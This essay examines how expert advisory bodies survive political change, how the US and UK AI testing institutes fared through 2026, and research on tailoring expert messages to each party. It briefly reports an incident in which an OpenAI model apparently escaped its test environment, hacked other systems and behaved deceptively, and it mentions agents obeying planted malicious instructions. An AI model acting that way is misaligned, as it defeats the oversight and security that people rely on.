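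For more than a decade, Conservative and Labour politicians both worked within this system. A Conservative government asked for the committee's advice before adopting the goal of net zero emissions by 2050. But in 2023 the Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, delayed several measures that the committee had counted on, and the government left it without a permanent chair for a long time. In October 2025 the Conservatives, now in opposition, promised to repeal the act if they returned to power.

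Labour has kept the act, so the climate committee still has its legal role at the end of 2026, but its standing is weaker than it was because the next election could end that role. The legal duty to consult the committee worked well while both main parties wanted the policy it served. The committee's users have to agree that Britain should cut its emissions on a legal timetable, whereas the budget office's users need only agree that bills have costs.

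### What experts do after expulsion

Dismissed advisers often keep working together. The EPA's specialists on particulate matter met again in October 2019, a year after the agency dismissed them, at a meeting hosted by the Union of Concerned Scientists. Christopher Frey, who had earlier chaired the agency's clean air committee, chaired the independent panel, which followed the official procedure as closely as it could, including by holding a public meeting. The panel concluded that the annual limit on fine particles, then 12 micrograms per cubic meter of air, was too weak, and recommended a limit between 8 and 10. The EPA kept the limit at 12 in 2020.

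After Biden took office, Frey joined the agency and later ran its research office. In 2024 the EPA lowered the limit to 9, within the range the independent panel had recommended. The panel's effect on this decision is hard to isolate, because the agency's own staff had found much the same evidence in 2020 and a newly appointed official committee also favored a lower limit. But the panel's report gave the new administration a scientific case already written by people who knew the procedure. In November 2025 Trump's EPA asked a court to strike down the new limit.

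Medical groups had more ways to influence vaccine policy because many people besides the health secretary make decisions about vaccines. The American Academy of Pediatrics, which pediatricians were used to consulting, began publishing recommendations that differed from the government's. In September 2025 California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint vaccine advice, and several northeastern states set up a similar group. By early 2026 more than twenty states, most of them with Democratic governors, had said they would not follow all of the federal changes. The main association of health insurers had promised to keep covering every vaccine that the government recommended before the new committee's votes until the end of 2026.

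The experts kept much of their influence over doctors, insurers and sympathetic states, but lost it over decisions that federal law assigns to the committee, such as which vaccines poor and uninsured children get free through a federal program. Their influence also became more partisan, because state governments now helped determine whose advice clinics followed. The doctors' advice may have been no more political than before, but Republican governors had a new reason to associate it with Democrats.

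Other groups have copied these methods. After the government closed a committee that advised the Census Bureau in 2025, its members set up an independent version, which published recommendations its members agreed on. The Union of Concerned Scientists is now helping former EPA advisers on children's health and clean air to do the same. Such groups can keep experts together for a later government, which may be valuable, and can monitor an official committee from outside. However, they usually lack the access to unpublished drafts and agency staff that made the official panels useful.

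### What protects an advisory body

The table compares some of these bodies by legal basis, who can dismiss the experts, and whether some routine decision requires their advice.

| Body | Legal basis | Who can dismiss the experts | Routine decision that needs them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President's Science Advisory Committee | President's decision | President | None | Abolished in 1973 |
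| Office of Technology Assessment | Act of Congress | A board with equal numbers from each party | None | Lost its funding in 1995 |
| Vaccine committee | Health department order, with duties set by law | Health secretary | Free vaccines for children, insurance coverage | Members replaced in 2025, no meetings from March to October 2026 |
| EPA clean air committee | Act of Congress | EPA administrator | Reviews of air quality limits | Members replaced in 2021 and again from 2025 |
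| Congressional Budget Office | Act of Congress | Either chamber of Congress | Cost estimates for bills | Intact, though the Senate majority got around it in 2025 |
| Climate panel | Agreement among governments | No single government | Assessments used in climate negotiations | Intact without the United States |
| Climate Change Committee | Act of Parliament | Four governments jointly | Legal limits on emissions | Intact, but the Conservatives promise repeal |

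A legal basis helps an advisory body survive. According to Bloomberg Law, Congress created more than 580 of the advisory committees, and agencies cannot close many of them on their own. This probably kept closures down. But a law doesn't guarantee funding, as the technology office's supporters discovered, and it doesn't keep particular people in their seats. Several committees that officials could not legally close have no members or no longer meet. The law gives dismissed experts grounds to sue, but the committee may stay empty even if they win.

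Being routinely needed protects an advisory body more than the experts who serve on it. The vaccine committee's votes determine what insurers pay for, so Kennedy had more reason to control it than to close it. No decision depended on the technology office's reports, so nobody needed to control it. The budget office has the same kind of power as the vaccine committee and could also have been taken over, but the legislators who can replace its director belong to parties that both expect to lose power eventually. The vaccine committee's members, by contrast, answered to one cabinet secretary.

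Having users in both parties therefore seems to matter most when those users also control appointments. The technology office had admirers in both parties, but newly elected Republicans barely knew it. "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one," Gibbons told The New York Times as the office closed. Doctors and insurers of every political persuasion used the vaccine committee's advice but had no say in who sat on it. After Kennedy acted, they could only go to court or make their own arrangements.

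These cases are few and famous, and historians rarely study bodies that give useful advice for decades without incident. Some features that look protective may therefore only accompany survival. Specialists thought highly of both the technology office and the old vaccine committee, but that didn't protect either one. Age may not be protective either, because a body may be old only because nobody with the power to close it has wanted to. The National Science Board was 75 years old when Trump dismissed its members.

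Neutrality alone doesn't protect an advisory body. The Congressional Budget Office and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) both avoided recommendations, but Congress closed OTA. The Cato Unbound essay suggests that a less neutral OTA might have survived with one party's support. That party would more likely have been the Democrats, who lost control of both chambers in 1994. Open loyalty to them would have protected OTA until that election and then given Republicans a stronger reason to close it. Advisers whom each party associates with the other can expect to be replaced when power changes hands, as has happened on the EPA's boards with each recent administration.

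Neutrality also can't prevent a conflict when a party's position contradicts the evidence. The technology office's study of missile defense offended Republicans because it concluded that Reagan's program probably wouldn't work, and a more tactful study would have had to reach the same conclusion or mislead Congress. Staying silent doesn't make an office safer either. The historian Gregory Kunkle, quoted in Cato Unbound, thought the technology office had avoided controversy so well that it risked "becoming invisible".

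Still, neutrality makes the other protections possible. Republicans could hold Clinton to the budget office's estimates in 1995 only because he could not plausibly call them Republican figures. The federal center that tests AI models, which the Commerce Department set up without an act of Congress, can be as neutral as the budget office. But it would also need both parties to want its results for a routine decision, such as whether the government may buy a model. Otherwise, legislators could let the center close even if they admire its work.

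## What has happened to the public bodies that assess AI

The US federal center that tests AI models has survived a change of president but has been renamed twice. By November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Britain founded a similar institute in the same month as the United States, has renamed it once, and spends about eight times as much on it.

| Date | American body | British body |
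|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | US AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| February 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | AI Security Institute |
| September 2026 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | AI Security Institute |

### Three names for one American center

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute during a summit on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. It placed the institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards and does almost no regulation.

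The US AI Safety Institute depended on companies' cooperation and could not block the release of a model. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it examine major new models before and after release. Later that year it and the British institute tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for biological, cyber and software abilities, and published the results.

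The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after Trump took office. That month the government reportedly sent nobody from the institute to an AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The center kept its work on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons but dropped fairness and social harms from its mission. It also took on new tasks, including assessing foreign AI systems and resisting foreign rules that the government considered a burden on American companies.

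The center's best-known report under that name, published in September 2025, found that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trailed American ones. AI agents built on the most secure DeepSeek model tested were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The results may well be right, but they suited an administration that wanted other countries to buy American AI, so they are poor evidence of how the center would handle a finding that embarrassed an American company.

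In 2026 the center lost two directors in four months (full account in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026). In April the government hired a director and fired that person within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026) and was still doing both jobs in November.

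By August the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems behaved, and members of Congress were asking why. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center. Instead, it issued a statement about the president's new AI task force, without giving a reason for the halt.

Meanwhile, the government's testing was becoming more important. In June Trump signed an executive order that lets officials examine the most advanced models for national security risks before release, if the developer agrees. The order gives them up to a month (Newsday, 2026), while an earlier draft had asked for 90 days (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). By October the Commerce Department had managed such reviews of top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (Curi, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*,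 2026).

In September a coalition of groups asked the administration to publish its framework for these reviews. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, they argued that legislators needed to see the framework before writing their own rules. Outsiders thus knew that officials were examining the strongest models, but not what the officials looked for or found.

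The third name came from Trump's September 29 order that federal agencies replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced the change. By the next afternoon, NIST's web page on AI, first published in 2017, was titled *Super intelligence*.

### Closer to the White House

In October The Information, a technology news site, reported a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) adds that about six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the center. That was around the time the government hired and fired the director.

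In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House arrangement was informal. The center's officials had been asked to report to a White House office, although the center still belonged to the Commerce Department. Both sources spoke anonymously, so the details are somewhat uncertain, but the two news reports broadly agree.

Critics fear that political appointees will change or bury findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. Others argue that working near the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Its allocation is $10 million a year, and OpenAI, whose models the center tests, has asked policymakers to increase its funding.

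The halt in publishing fits the critics' account, but it might have had an innocent cause. The center may have held back detailed reports on how a model helps with hacking because they are useful to hackers, or its small staff may have been too busy with reviews to write for the public. Nobody in government has offered either explanation. The more hopeful account also lacks evidence so far. The center's officials have gained contact with powerful people, but there has been no reported increase in its budget.

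The informality is a problem under either account, because if a White House official privately asks a tester to soften a paragraph, Congress will probably never hear about it. When the Environmental Protection Agency moved its scientists into the administrator's office, it did so in public, and legislators could object. A published report that criticized an American company's newest model would be the best reassurance that officials aren't making such requests.

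### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September, gives the government's testers no formal role. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

Mascellino describes four layers of checks in the two-page text. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and after release. This monitoring covers cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and the company should also make sure its models don't break into computer systems. A separate team inside the company checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. All three report to a committee of independent board members, who make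 sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding.

On December 3, the companies and the administration agreed on the accord's first dates. Each company is to hire its outside auditor by December 31, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. Auditors may therefore start work before the standards for the controls they are auditing are settled. The accord is "nonbinding", according to a Semafor article quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company that misses a date risks little more than embarrassment.

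By November, the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Its officials rely partly on securities law, according to Curi. They reason that once auditors report a problem to a company's board, directors who hide it from investors could face serious legal trouble. This is a real incentive, particularly for companies with publicly traded shares. But securities law mainly requires companies to be honest with investors, so a company can disclose a danger without reducing it. Investors bought Anthropic's shares even though its prospectus warned of catastrophic risks.

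The industry could also form a self-regulatory organization to write and enforce its own safety standards. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may allow one. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a similar body for stockbrokers. That body can fine brokers or expel them from the business, and the commission can overrule it. An AI version would need a similar supervisor to have much force, but no federal agency has that job.

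Clayton leads the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that Trump announced on October 4 to develop AI policy. Its members include Vance and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The administration is divided over the task force's work. Curi reports that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, have quietly encouraged some oversight, while David Sacks and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, are wary of anything that might slow AI companies down.

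The force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to make recommendations. By then Democrats will control Congress, so any recommendation that requires a law will need their votes.

Technical experts contribute mainly through a report that the White House's AI task force commissioned from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The last topic is close to the AI safety community's central worry.

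However, most of the members Trump chose for the council earlier in 2026 were technology executives and investors rather than people who study the problem. They included Zuckerberg and Huang, whose companies signed the accord. These members know a great deal about AI, but any strict recommendation would also cost them money. Scott Kupor, who chairs the force with Clayton, told Curi that his first priority was to hear from the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries.

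Independent researchers may have a better opportunity as auditors. Few organizations know how to test whether a frontier model is hiding its abilities, and several of them are part of the AI safety community. But the companies will choose the auditors, and the accord does not require anyone to publish the findings.

### Britain's institute

Britain's institute grew out of a task force that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up in 2023 with £100 million. Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute at a security conference in Munich. Three days earlier, Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris summit's declaration, and some observers suspected the new name was meant to please Washington.

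Kyle said the institute would concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also formed a team with the Home Office to study how criminals use AI, including for fraud and child sexual abuse. Otherwise its research changed little. It continued to study how people might lose control of AI systems, and in July 2025 it started a £15 million fund for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

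The British institute has more than 100 technical staff, many of them from leading AI companies and universities. The Associated Press puts the American center's budget at about an eighth of the institute's, which implies that Britain spends roughly $80 million a year. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, so it spends around 40 times as much per person on this work.

The British institute also continued to publish. Its December 2025 report on trends in frontier AI described tests of more than 30 models over two years. The researchers found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested. But getting biological information from one newer model took more than seven hours of expert work, compared with about ten minutes for a model released six months earlier. Legislators can learn from these results that safeguards are improving but none is yet reliable.

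Britain's experience suggests that testers can be close to a head of government and still publish their findings. In 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, made the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, his AI adviser, and the trends report came out a few months later. But letting testers publish is easier for British ministers than for American ones, because AI matters less in British elections and most of the companies the institute might embarrass are based in California. Nobody knows how freely the institute would publish if it were testing Britain's most valuable companies in an election year.

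Like the American center, the British institute relies on voluntary access from companies and cannot block a release. Its budget, staff and publishing depend on ministers' continued support because no act of Parliament protects them.

### The international assessments

The governments that met at Bletchley Park also commissioned a review of the evidence on AI risks, which became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern AI, leads the writing, and staff at the British institute coordinate it. About 100 experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025. Thirty countries and several international organizations nominated advisers, but the writers had the final say on the text. The report summarizes research and does not recommend policies.

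The Biden administration took part in the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, which was published nine days after Trump took office. When the second edition came out in February 2026, the United States was reportedly not among the governments backing it, although American officials had commented on drafts.

The Trump administration opposed the United Nations more openly. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve as individuals and write a yearly summary of the evidence. The following February it approved the members, who include two American academics, by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and an American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's authority.

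American opposition can't close either project, because other governments support them. But it probably limits their influence in the United States, where that influence matters most because American companies build most of the strongest models. Governments don't have to approve the wording of either assessment, as they do with the climate panel's summaries, so they can ignore the assessments more easily.

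The international assessors rely heavily on published research, so they have less to assess when the American center stops publishing its tests.

### What the new names bought

The new name probably helped the American center survive. Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI but kept the office that had done much of the technical work, and Republicans could more easily defend a center for "standards and innovation" than a safety institute founded by a Democrat. The evidence is weak, because the name and the mission changed on the same day. The administration might have kept an office that tested Chinese models and studied cyberattacks under any name.

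Access has also grown. In 2024 the institute had testing agreements with two companies. By late 2026 the government was reviewing models from at least three, and the center's officials had direct access to the White House. The reviews followed the June order, which Trump signed in response to fears of AI-assisted cyberattacks, so the change of name explains little of this growth.

The clearest evidence of the center's influence comes from its work with companies. In 2025 its researchers found security flaws in an OpenAI agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But OpenAI had every reason to want those flaws fixed. A finding that a model should not be released at all would be a much harder test, and because the center's reports are unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether it has ever made one.

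The latest name also creates a problem for specialists, who had used "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses people, the kind many of them fear most. Federal agencies now use nearly the same term for all AI. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition.

Outside groups have started using the term too. In November the Foundation for American Innovation renamed its AI policy program "Super Intelligence Policy". Hammond's *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* limits the term to persistent, goal-directed agents that outperform human experts in several ways. That definition excludes spam filters, which the government's usage includes. An expert who warns a senator about super intelligence will now have to explain which definition they are using.

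## Changing the message to suit a party, and the cost to credibility

An expert who briefs both a Republican and a Democratic senator will probably adjust the talk for each. Most of these changes do no harm, since people listen better when a speaker uses familiar words and starts with something they care about. But some changes leave a senator with a false idea of what the expert found.

### Four degrees of tailoring

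Suppose researchers find that a new American AI model helps people with little training plan a biological attack. It helps a good deal with the planning but only slightly with the laboratory work, and a Chinese model gives about as much help. The researchers want both parties to support testing such models before release.

Experts can start by choosing different words for each party. They might ask a Republican to support "national security testing" and a Democrat to support "safety testing", and describe the same test to both. Renaming the American AI safety institute was partly a change of this kind.

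They can also lead with different reasons. They might start with China and terrorists who might use the model when meeting a Republican, and with a powerful company selling a product that no outsider has checked, and perhaps the jobs it hopes to automate, when meeting a Democrat. Experts have to choose what to raise first in a short meeting, but their emphasis can mislead even when everything they say is true. A senator who hears only about China, for example, may conclude that American models are safe.

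Changing the recommendation is a bigger step. The researchers might ask the Republican for voluntary tests and tighter export controls on chips, and ask the Democrat for a law requiring tests. They can do this honestly if they think each measure would help and are willing to say which they prefer, but not if they tell the Republican that voluntary tests would be enough while expecting them to fail.

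Finally, experts can leave out or alter findings. They might give the Republican only the Chinese model's results, or let the Democrat believe that the American model helps as much in the laboratory as with planning.

Persuasion turns into misreporting when it leaves the listener with a wrong belief about what the experts found, how sure they are, or what they think would work. Nobody can mention everything in a twenty-minute briefing, so an omission matters mainly if the missing fact might have changed the listener's mind. One way to check is to imagine senators from opposing parties comparing notes after separate briefings. The briefings can differ in emphasis but should describe the same set of results.

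### What reframing gains

Moral reframing means arguing for a position from the listener's moral values instead of the speaker's own. In six studies published in 2015, psychologists tested it on issues including same-sex marriage, universal health care, military spending and making English the official language. Arguments that appealed to the other side's values were typically more persuasive, but people seldom make them unprompted. The researchers offered participants a chance at a $50 bonus for writing arguments that would win over their opponents. Fewer than 10 percent of the arguments appealed to the opponents' values, and about a third of the liberals attacked conservative morality.

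The Association for Psychological Science's *Moral Gridlock?* describes research by Rabia Kodapanakkal and colleagues on how people form views about new technologies. Moral and economic arguments were about equally persuasive, but moral arguments could also make people less willing to compromise. An AI bill that needs votes from both parties might therefore do better if its supporters frame it around costs.

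Research on climate policy gives less reason to expect much from reframing. Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, ran two survey experiments with 1,664 people in total. Some participants read the usual justification for cutting emissions, reducing the risks of climate change. Others read that cutting emissions would bring new technology and green jobs, build stronger communities or improve health. Vox (2016) reports that the researchers measured support for climate action in three ways and found no consistent effect of any justification, even among climate skeptics. They advised advocates to keep talking mainly about climate risk.

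The two sets of results do not directly conflict, because listing extra benefits is different from appealing to someone's moral values. Climate change had also been a partisan issue for a long time by 2016, and many participants had probably heard these arguments before. Voters have had less time to settle their views on AI, so a new argument might have more effect.

The best evidence on AI messages specifically comes from Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). In a dial test, people show their reactions by turning a dial up or down as they listen. Engagious held two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

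In the first round, Engagious told participants to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The executives were speaking against their own interest, which should have made them more persuasive, but not to a listener who dislikes them or thinks they are boasting about how powerful their products are.

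Before the second round, details emerged of an incident in which an OpenAI model got out of its test environment, hacked others and behaved deceptively. Engagious, which calls this the Hugging Face incident after a company that hosts AI models, replaced the executives' warnings with an account of it. Most participants had not heard the story. Many were horrified, and a catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

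Engagious concluded that one sequence of topics worked with all four groups. It starts with current problems such as jobs, data centers and harm to children, then moves to the Hugging Face incident, possible catastrophes and finally specific rules. Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" in general but reluctantly accepted specific measures, such as a "kill switch" and a duty to report incidents. They worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips. Some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China unconstrained, and most of those men favored a binding international agreement.

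These results suggest that nearly the same message can work for both parties' supporters, with China added for conservatives. But Engagious does not report how many people took part, and focus groups are small. It also changed several parts of the script between rounds, so the incident may not explain all of the improvement. Engagious wrote the opposing, optimistic script too, which participants found weak, and a company with a billion-dollar product would presumably write a better one.

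Reframing may also be the wrong tool for the most important disagreement, which is about existential risk. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down 1,943 conclusions about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, 209 of them about existential risk. On that subject, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treated human extinction as unacceptable, but disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Values mattered more when guests discussed friendships with AI companions.

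Podcast guests are not typical voters, and Koçak and colleagues analyzed only the reasons guests gave, which may not be their real ones. Still, if the disagreement is about forecasts, a skeptical senator needs evidence of the danger more than an argument that fits conservative values.

### Why a safe answer can be worthless

An expert may also change the message for fear of seeming to belong to the other side. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, shows how this fear can destroy the value of advice even when the expert and the listener want the same thing. His opening example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policymaker may suspect her of racism and ignore her advice on other subjects. If she instead recommends affirmative action to protect her reputation, the policymaker learns nothing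 from her.

In Morris's model, an adviser gives advice twice. Each time, the risk is equally likely to be severe or mild, and the adviser has imperfect evidence about which it is. Some advisers are honest and want the best decision, while others are biased and always want stricter rules. The listener doesn't know which kind the adviser is, but finds out after each decision whether the risk was severe.

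Biased advisers warn more often than honest ones, so any warning, even a correct one, makes the listener more suspicious of the adviser. The table uses Morris's formulas to calculate this effect for a legislator who at first thinks the adviser is equally likely to be honest or biased. In this example, an honest adviser's evidence is right three times in four, and a biased adviser always warns. The table gives the legislator's confidence that the adviser is honest after the first round of advice, and how far a second warning would then raise the legislator's belief in a severe risk from 50 percent.

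| First advice | What the risk turned out to be | Confidence that the adviser is honest | Belief after a second warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Severe | 43% | 57% |
| Warning | Mild | 20% | 53% |
| Reassurance | Severe or mild | 100% | 75% |

An adviser who correctly warned of a danger ends up with less influence than one who gave false reassurance. This tempts even a selfless adviser to hide a danger now to be believed later. In this example, the adviser gives in once the second decision matters about twelve times as much as the first. An AI safety researcher reasons the same way when they say nothing alarming about this year's model to keep a senator's trust until a truly dangerous model arrives.

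When honest advisers reassure more often, the remaining warnings look even more suspicious. Biased advisers then have less reason to warn too, and if everyone cares enough about reputation, advice no longer depends on the evidence. The legislator in the earlier example thinks there is a 30 percent chance of a severe risk. If the adviser would offer reassurance in all 1,000 cases, including the 300 severe ones, the legislator still thinks the chance is 30 percent after hearing it.

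Holding back some warnings also does damage. In the earlier example, a neutral adviser's reassurance lowered the legislator's estimate to 10 percent. If the same adviser holds back half of the warnings, the correct estimate after a reassurance is 22 percent, but a legislator who doesn't know this will still estimate 10 percent.

In 2026, an AI safety researcher might play down a risk to Republicans for fear of sounding like a Democrat who wants to regulate everything, and play up the same risk to Democrats for fear of sounding like an industry apologist. The problem remains when listeners suspect bias in both directions. Morris notes that if advisers can report many degrees of severity, their answers then tend to cluster in the middle, where a listener can't tell a moderate risk from an extreme one.

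In Morris's account, suspicion can also do some good by restraining biased advisers and helping listeners learn whom to trust. Changing words is harmless as long as listeners can work out what the speaker means, so saying "national security testing" does no harm if the senator knows what the test involves.

Morris's main result requires the present decision to be relatively unimportant, and it assumes that advisers do not value honesty for its own sake, which is unfair to many scientists. It also requires evidence that the listener cannot check, because concern for their reputations would keep advisers honest if they could later prove what they had seen. Published tests that other laboratories can repeat therefore protect an expert from this trap much better than private impressions do. Forecasts about losing control of AI and government test results that outsiders cannot read offer less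 protection.

### Endorsements and ordinary advocacy

In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. In *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) tested how learning of the endorsement affects readers. In the summer of 2021 he gave half of 4,260 Americans a summary of it and the other half a notice about the journal's new design.

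Trump supporters who read about the endorsement trusted Nature much less than those who read about the design. Their ratings were 0.85 standard deviations lower for how well informed the journal was and 0.63 lower for how unbiased it was, both large effects for a short message. Zhang also offered participants articles from several sources on how well vaccines worked against new Covid-19 variants. Among Trump supporters, 37 percent of those who read about the design asked for Nature's article, and the share was 14 percentage points lower among those who read about the endorsement. The Delta variant was spreading at the time, so some people were apparently turning down useful health information.

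Biden supporters' trust in the journal rose slightly, if at all, and the endorsement showed little sign of changing anyone's opinion of either candidate. The loss of trust in the journal was two to three times as large among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure it had happened. This suggests that an AI testing organization with no political reputation has the most to lose from its first endorsement.

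Zhang points out that the experiment doesn't measure what the real endorsement did, or how long the effect lasts. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, reran his analysis on the same data and confirmed the loss of trust in *Nature*. They found weaker evidence for his finding that Trump supporters also lost some trust in American scientists in general.

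Newer experiments have found similar results. Syropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science*, ran three experiments with 6,281 people, using several journals' statements from the 2020 and 2024 elections. Trust in science fell among moderates as well as conservatives, so an expert can't assume that taking the Democrats' side would offend only committed Republicans.

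Advocating a policy seems to damage credibility much less. In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues showed more than 1,200 Americans one of six versions of a Facebook post by an invented climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson. The versions ranged from reporting evidence to demanding a particular policy. *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, an article in The Conversation by one of the researchers, reports that Wilson kept his credibility when he called for action on climate change, or even for limits on emissions from coal plants, and lost some only when he called for more nuclear power plants.

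The study did not test partisan statements, and conservatives found Wilson less credible than other people did, whatever he wrote. Climate scientist Simon Donner warned that the study was no "green light" for scientists to say anything they liked, according to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017). Donner had earlier proposed a scale of advocacy, on which the risk to scientists' credibility grows as more of their own values enter into it. Zhang uses this scale to reconcile the two experiments, since telling people how to vote is further along it than supporting a limit on emissions.

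Later studies of climate scientists mostly fit that picture:

- Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, asked 996 Dutch people to read a text about replacing garden tiles with plants. Readers found the scientist slightly more credible when he urged them to do it, though they felt no more called to action. Few subjects are less divisive than garden tiles.
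- Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, ran two American experiments, with 491 and 636 people. Activist scientists seemed slightly less competent and more hypocritical than others. When the activism involved breaking the law, people also trusted the scientist's field less.
- Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, tested scientists' support for protests against oil and gas drilling on 2,856 Americans, and found that it did little to change opinions on drilling.

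Thürmer and colleagues also describe an experiment in which scientists gained credibility when they suggested education campaigns but not when they recommended regulation. AI safety experts usually recommend regulation, so they should expect less goodwill than Dr. Wilson got. *Climate advocacy and activism by scientists*, a review of this research by Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues (2026), concludes that the effects of advocacy depend on the scientist, the audience, the kind of advocacy and the political setting.

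Audiences also notice when scientists show party loyalty outside their own subject. Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2024), in *Politicized Scientists*, asked 1,700 Americans to rate fictional academics whose Twitter posts showed different politics. On average, people rated politically neutral scientists most credible, strongly Democratic ones 11 percent less credible, and strongly Republican ones 39 percent less. Democrats rated neutral and Democratic scientists about equally, while Republicans tended to favor moderately Republican ones. A second sample of 2,000 people gave the same main result.

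An AI expert who tries to please Republicans by sounding like one might therefore lose more credibility with the general public than an expert who sounds like a Democrat. But the posts were about subjects such as abortion and immigration, which few people expect an AI expert to discuss. In a separate survey of 128 scientists, most expected a bigger penalty than the experiment found, so some may be keeping quiet about more than they need to.

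Messling and colleagues (2025), who interviewed 47 climate scientists for *Advocacy – defending science or destroying it?*, point out that advocacy might make other scientists, not just the public, doubt a colleague's objectivity. This could particularly harm the AI safety community, since many AI researchers outside it already doubt its main claims.

### Advocates and honest brokers

The political scientist Roger Pielke describes four roles experts can play in politics. A pure scientist publishes research without considering its political use, and a science arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers. An issue advocate argues for a particular choice, while an honest broker sets out the choices and their likely results and leaves the decision to others. On AI, an arbiter would report how well a model did on a test of biological knowledge. An advocate would tell Congress to require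 the test. An honest broker would compare mandatory testing with voluntary testing, a pause in development, and no action.

In *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, Pielke argues that an institution has more to lose from partisan advocacy than an individual does, because its authority depends on serving everyone. He accepts open advocacy, and writes that he often speaks politically himself, but he objects to people who claim neutrality while promoting one side. An expert who misreported results to suit a party would be doing this, because listeners would mistake an advocate for an arbiter.

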